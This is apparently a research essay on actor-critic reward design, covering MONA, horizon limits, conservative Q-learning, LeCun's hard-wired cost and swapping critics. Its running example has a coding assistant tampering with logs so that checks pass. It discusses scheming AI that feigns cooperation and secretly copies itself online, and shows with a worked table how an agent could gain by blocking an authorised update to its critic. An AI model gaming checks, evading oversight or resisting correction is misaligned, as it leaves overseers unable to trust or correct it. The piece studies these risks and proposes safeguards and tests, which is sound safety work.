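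A version of Ngo and Shah's disagreement came up again in 2025, when Steven Byrnes argued in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that nearly all the reward functions in use will eventually produce AI that schemes. Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. He defines scheming as pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm, even if no chance ever comes. He had in mind mainly a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, but he thought the argument applied equally to language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from RL rather than pretraining.

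He argues that the learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Because overseers will miss some lies, training sometimes rewards breaking the rule, but it consistently rewards following the rule unless one can get away with breaking it. Over time, the AI comes to follow the second motive. He expects this to generalise badly, because an AI that wants almost anything could get more of it by secretly copying itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power and help the original. He grants that the argument isn't conclusive, since RL doesn't always find the most effective strategy.

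An overseer's approval is also behaviourist if it depends only on what the actor visibly does, so the argument applies to MONA. Within one step, an actor can learn to avoid getting caught. But putting a copy of itself on the internet would benefit it only many steps later, and MONA gives no credit for that. Byrnes considered this objection and said he ruled out MONA mainly because he doubted it could produce capable systems. His secondary worry was that a design meant to give an AI only short-term desires might accidentally give it long-term ones too.

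A commenter who favoured MONA thought the objection worked even for ordinary RL. Every reward covers actions from some limited period, $T$. Seeking power increases reward only if the benefits arrive within $T$, which is short at present. The commenter agreed that long-term desires could arise by accident, and gave this as a reason for wanting MONA anyway, but said it supported concluding that "this might happen", not doom. Byrnes agreed, and edited the post to make clear this was a secondary point.

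He didn't accept the point about $T$. People can imagine a plan that takes decades, find its results attractive and start on it, and the rewards they have had don't set a fixed limit on how far ahead they plan. His ten-year-old son was pursuing a 30-year career plan, three times as long as the boy's life so far. The example shows that a learner can plan well beyond its experience. It is weaker evidence about how often a trained network would do so, because a child also has inborn drives that a network may lack.

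Another commenter expected $T$ itself to grow to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable work depends on long memory. The commenter also doubted that developers could divide that work into small pieces. Under MONA, $T$ is the length of one step, so this concern matters only if developers lengthen the steps to keep up with competitors. The point about the boy's career applies however short the steps are. The MONA experiments can't settle that point, because their episodes ended after two steps or at most 50 moves, and none of them tested whether the agents had acquired aims beyond the episode.

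## Constraining and replacing the critic

Even an actor that can plan on its own gets its training signal, or its final ranking of options, from the critic. Developers can therefore limit what the critic can reward by shortening its horizon, capping its scores, making its estimates pessimistic for unfamiliar actions, or adding a fixed component that training can't alter. If these limits fail, developers can replace the critic.

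### Shortening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues describe a setting $M$ that fixes how many later steps of reward the actor optimises, with approval standing in for everything after that:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_{a_t}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ r^I_t + \gamma r^I_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^M r^I_{t+M} + r^A_{t+M+1} \right]$$

Unlike a discount factor alone, this preserves most of the weight of nearby rewards and removes rewards past the cutoff from the objective.

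A horizon limit can exclude a hack only if the hack takes more steps than the useful plan. In Camera Dropbox, cheating took more moves than pushing in one box, so a moderate horizon helped the agent do the task without teaching it to cheat. In the bug report example, preparing a fix and tampering with the logs are both rewarded at the second step. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore counts both rewards and tampers, because it values tampering at 4.5 and the fix at 2.7. Discounting doesn't help either, since it reduces both rewards by the same proportion and 5 is more than 3.

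Developers can also limit how far ahead the critic itself forecasts, but the usual way of training one defeats the limit. If the estimate for this step relies on the estimate for the next step, which relies on the one after, credit travels back from any distance. A real limit of $k$ steps needs a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining:

$$V_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V_{k-1}(s')\right], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

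### Capping scores and penalising the unfamiliar

A cap on the scores can't put a bad action below a good one. If the critic scores preparing at 2.7 and tampering at 4.5, a cap of 2 makes them equal, and the actor then chooses between them based on its existing habits. That is still an improvement if the habits are good.

Pessimism can reverse a ranking. Conservative Q-learning is a method for offline RL, in which a system learns from fixed records and can't try out its guesses. Ordinary critics tend to overestimate some actions that the records rarely contain, and the actor then picks those actions. One version of the method trains the critic to minimise

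$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

averaged over recorded states. Here $y$ is the usual target (reward plus discounted later value), $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour in the records and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The first part lowers the scores of actions the actor favours and raises the scores of recorded ones. With an exact fit, the result is

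$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that its critic's average score for the actor's choices is no higher than their true average value if the policy changes slowly enough.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the records contain quick patches 60% of the time. The table gives the pessimistic score of each first action for an actor that always takes that action.

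| First action | Ordinary score | Score if 38% of records prepare and 2% tamper | Score if 2% prepare and 38% tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Prepare | 2.7 | 2.54 | −2.20 |
| Tamper | 4.5 | −0.40 | 4.34 |

When tampering is rare in the records, preparing becomes the best fixed choice under pessimism. When tampering is common, pessimism protects it and penalises the proper fix, because pessimism guards against errors about unfamiliar actions, not against a faulty reward that is well documented in the records.

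The protection is also weaker than it looks in the middle column. The penalty depends on how often the actor takes an action, so an actor that mixes its choices can tamper occasionally with little penalty. By the pessimistic estimate, its best mix at $\alpha = 0.1$ is to tamper about 22% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 cuts that to 5%, but the actor then settles for the quick patch in 39% of cases because it has to stay closer to the records.

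On simulated control tasks, conservative Q-learning often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows its performance falling on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random behaviour in the records grew. An actor that has to stay close to mostly random records can't stray far towards the few expert examples. The paper's measure of how far a policy has departed from the records therefore has a ceiling, $\Delta$:

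$$\delta(s) = \min\left\{\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},\ \Delta\right\}$$

Without the ceiling, the sum is also how much one update underestimates the state's value, up to the factor $\alpha$. It is zero when the actor's behavior exactly matches the behavior in the records.

### A hard-wired cost beside a trainable critic

The best-known design with a fixed component is by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches an agent with separate modules for perception, memory, acting, predicting the world and computing a cost, plus a "configurator" that sets the others up for each task. The agent tries to keep the cost low, so here a low number is good. The cost of a state has two parts:

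$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs $IC_i$ measure present discomfort, such as that caused by damage or a low battery. Designers hard-wire them, and LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change them, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. The trainable costs $TC_j$ are the critic. It retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost that followed some time later from memory, and learns to predict that cost from the state. In the simplest version it minimises $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$.

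To act with care, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor adjusts the sequence until the total is as low as it can get, carries out the first action and starts again. This is a long-horizon planner with a run-time critic, so it has none of the protection that myopic training offers. What it has is a fixed definition of what the critic is supposed to predict. (*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that changes in the critic stand for the influence of culture, norms and other people, which would make the critic the part where an agent picks up manners.)

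Fixing the intrinsic cost doesn't fix the total. Suppose preparing a fix has an intrinsic cost of 1 and altering the logs has an intrinsic cost of 4, and the critic forecasts a further cost of 2 either way. The totals are 3 and 6, and the agent prepares. There are two ways for this to go wrong while the hard-wired numbers stay as they are:

- The critic has never seen altered logs and wrongly forecasts a cost of −2 after them. Tampering now totals 2 and wins.
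- The configurator, which sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, turns the weight on altered logs down to 0.1 for some task. Tampering now totals 2.4 and wins.

Designers could close the first gap by limiting the critic's forecasts to a range narrower than the margin between the hard-wired costs. If forecasts stay between 0 and 2, tampering has a cost of at least 4 and preparing has a cost of at most 3. But the critic could then no longer warn of any future cost above 2. To close the second gap, designers would need to set a minimum weight that the configurator can't lower.

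### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that LeCun's design gives no good reason to expect a controllable AI. Part of his case is that an agent whose hard-wired costs give it drives such as hunger, pain or curiosity gains from controlling its own situation, for example by arranging to recharge without asking anyone. LeCun also mentions social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write them. If designers trained a classifier on video labelled for company, joy and praise and then froze it, the AI could get a top score by strapping people into beds on a heroin drip while they thanked it.

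He makes a separate point about the trainable critic, which has to judge plans unlike anything in its experience. The planner picks whichever plan has the lowest estimated cost, so if the critic badly underestimates the cost of some strange plan, the search will tend to find it, and the plan will look to the AI like a clever solution. One wrong forecast about one reachable plan is enough for this to happen, as with the altered logs, even if the trainable part never takes over the agent.

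The natural answer is pessimism, which means penalising unfamiliar plans. In a footnote, Byrnes sees the kernel of a promising approach in this, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the AI's ability to learn new things and do research. A system built to invent things has to value some actions that nobody has recorded. Conservative Q-learning has a small version of this problem when its records are mostly random.

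One commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would read the world model's internal variables instead of raw video, which changes some of the problems. Byrnes agreed that the frozen classifier might then generalise better. But people would have to label variables they can't interpret, and those variables would keep changing as the world model learned, so a fixed cost function could start scoring the same situation differently.

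Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes a controller that tracks how much social costs contribute to decisions compared with costs for things like power and resources. It also suggests that some conflict between these costs could be necessary, because a totally obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A later proposal, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training* (2023), drops the cost module and trains the agent's policies on a language model's output, which leaves no costs to balance and no separate critic to constrain.

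Nobody can test the objection on LeCun's agent, because the design isn't finished. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to train the critic as an unsolved problem. In a 2024 lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun still described the approach as a route to "steerable and safe" AI. The evidence so far favors Byrnes. A hard-wired cost constrains the agent only where the critic's errors are smaller than the hard-wired margin, and nothing in the published design ensures that they are.

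### Swapping a critic that works at run time

Value-guided decoding is the main way to give a language model a run-time critic, and developers can swap that critic between one choice and the next. For each choice:

1. The actor gives a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each possible next piece of text.
2. The critic scores each option by how well the finished answer is likely to turn out.
3. The system reweights the probabilities, with $\beta$ setting how much the critic counts:

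$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

4. It draws an option from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The same steps work for whole actions. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the coding assistant on its own would patch quickly 60% of the time, prepare 30% and tamper 10%.

| Critic in use | Quick | Prepare | Tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
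| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Outcome-trained (1, 2.7, 4.5) | 11% | 30% | 60% |
| The same critic, capped at 2 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Overseer's scores (1, 1.5, 0) | 53% | 44% | 3% |

Replacing the outcome-trained critic with the overseer's scores cuts tampering from 60% to 3% without changing the actor. The cap could only produce a tie when the actor always took the top score. It is much more effective here because the actor's own leanings still affect its choices. If all scores lie within a range of width $c$, the critic can multiply the probability of any action by at most $e^{\beta c}$. With a range of 2, an action that the actor would take once in 10,000 choices happens at most about once in 1,350, which is still often for an assistant that makes thousands of choices a day.

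Google researchers published a method of this kind, controlled decoding, in 2023. Their critic learns to look at an unfinished answer and predict the reward that the finished one will get. The system can use these predictions to reweight every token, or to keep the highest-scoring of several sampled blocks of text. The researchers found that a critic trained with one language model also improved another model's answers without further tuning, and that they could combine critics for different rewards at run time. A 2025 method called Q♯ learns the optimal score for this kind of reweighting. Its developers reported that it did better in mathematics than earlier methods while staying closer to the original model.

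Researchers have found similar results in robotics. Value-Guided Policy Steering, from 2024, samples several actions from a robot's policy and ranks them with a critic trained on recorded data. One critic improved five policies over a total of 12 tasks, without access to their weights. RoboMonkey, a 2025 successor, chooses among sampled and slightly altered actions with a vision-language model trained to judge them. Its developers reported gains of 9 percentage points on familiar tasks and 25 on unfamiliar ones.

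These experiments are good evidence that a critic can be detached from its actor, since the same critic works with actors it never trained with. But they measured performance, and mostly kept the critic while changing the actor. None replaced a critic that had been rewarding a hack to see whether the hack stopped. A new critic also can't lead to a good action that the actor never suggests.

### Retraining after a swap

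Replacing a training-time critic changes the actor only through retraining, and the result depends on whether the actor still tries the behaviour the new critic prefers. The always-cheating policy in Camera Dropbox did unlearn its hack, but the grid was so small that the policy could easily come across the alternative. Even when retraining succeeds, the actor keeps its own foresight.

In LeCun's design, the agent can choose actions by planning, but planning is slow, so it also trains quick policies to imitate the planned actions and then acts on them without consulting the cost. Replacing the critic would change the planned actions at once, but the quick policies would keep producing actions based on the old critic until someone retrained each of them. Developers who replaced the critic and tested only the planning mode would miss this.

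### Would the system resist?

Replacing the critic works only if the system doesn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that future agents might actively stop people from patching them, or might be too widely distributed to patch. Byrnes says that keeping one's desires from being changed helps with almost any goal, as do staying switched on and gaining resources.

The incentive result for MONA suggests that a myopic actor has no reason to block an update to its critic. Suppose the assistant has ten steps of work left, each worth 2 under the present critic. After this step, developers plan to install a stricter critic, under which the same work will score 1. The assistant could spend this step blocking the update, which scores 0.

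| | Score now | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | $2 + 9 \times 1 = 11$ |
| Block the update | 0 | $0 + 9 \times 2 = 18$ |

A myopic actor compares 2 with 0 and chooses to work. An agent trained on the undiscounted total does better by blocking the update. It would only learn to do this if such updates happened within training episodes, or if it generalised from other cases where interference was rewarded. If the new critic gave higher scores than the old one, the same agent would gain by hastening the update, which is about as worrying.

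The argument so far covers only an actor whose scores don't take blocking into account. If the critic learns from outcomes, its data will include episodes where high scores followed a blocked update, and it will score blocking at 18 and working at 11. The myopic actor will then block. Its incentives still match the theorem, but the pair resists replacement because the current score already includes the later benefit of resisting.

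A human-labelled critic would need people to have approved of something similar, and they plausibly might have. Raters will rightly approve when an assistant doing security work stops strangers from altering the scoring service. A critic trained on those labels could easily also give a high score to blocking an authorised update that looks unusual. This could happen without anyone wanting to preserve the critic, and training rewards the critic only for matching the labels, not for surviving.

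A critic of either kind shouldn't score actions that would replace it. Developers can easily test how it would score such actions beforehand. They can also give any action that touches the scoring system a fixed low score, with a margin wider than the critic's range. The strongest protection is to replace the critic on machines that the actor can't access. Removing a run-time critic also removes its preference for staying in place, but an actor trained to protect a critic may keep that habit after the critic is gone.

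### A swap test

Despite his objections, Byrnes thinks it matters that such systems keep the critic in a separate data structure. Even if its contents are uninterpretable numbers, developers know where it is, what job it does and how it gets updated, and that changes which interventions they can consider. A commenter on his post doubted that the labels "actor" and "critic" mean much, arguing that both probably contain some planning and some model of the world, and that the actor may pursue something other than what the critic scores highly.

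Swapping the critic would be a way to find out for a given system. The developers need a second critic that is as competent as the first but disagrees with it about one kind of behaviour, such as altering logs. Let $b_{\text{old}}$ be how often the original pair does this, $b_{\text{swap}}$ how often it does so after the swap, and $b_{\text{new}}$ the rate for a pair trained with the second critic from the start. Then

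$$S = \frac{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{swap}}}{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}}$$

is the share of the expected change that the swap delivers. If the rates are 60% before the swap and 3% for the freshly trained pair, a fall to 5% gives $S = 0.96$ and a fall to 50% gives $S = 0.18$. With a training-time critic, developers would measure $S$ at intervals during retraining and compare the cost with that of starting afresh.

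A value near 1, including on tasks that neither critic saw in training, would favour the defenders of separation, because it would mean that the disputed behaviour came from the critic and disappeared when the critic was replaced. The original pair could still be unsafe, since a run-time critic that chooses every action would easily pass this test however dangerous its scores were.

A low value is harder to interpret, because the actor could simply have habits. The developers should look at what the actor does when the new critic blocks it from editing the logs. An actor with a habit keeps trying to edit them, or gives up. If it switches to changing the test settings, so that failures disappear in a way the new critic doesn't notice, it is still pursuing the old result. That would be strong evidence for the counterclaim, provided the new critic's scores didn't favour changing the settings.

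The developers could then repeat the test in a sandbox, where they warn the actor about the update and give it some way to delay it. As a control, they would announce the replacement of a part that has no effect on scores. If the actor interferes with both updates equally often, it is probably just avoiding interruptions to its work. If it interferes only when the critic is about to be replaced, something in the pair is protecting the critic. Scoring the same proposals with the new critic would show whether the old critic was the source of that protection.
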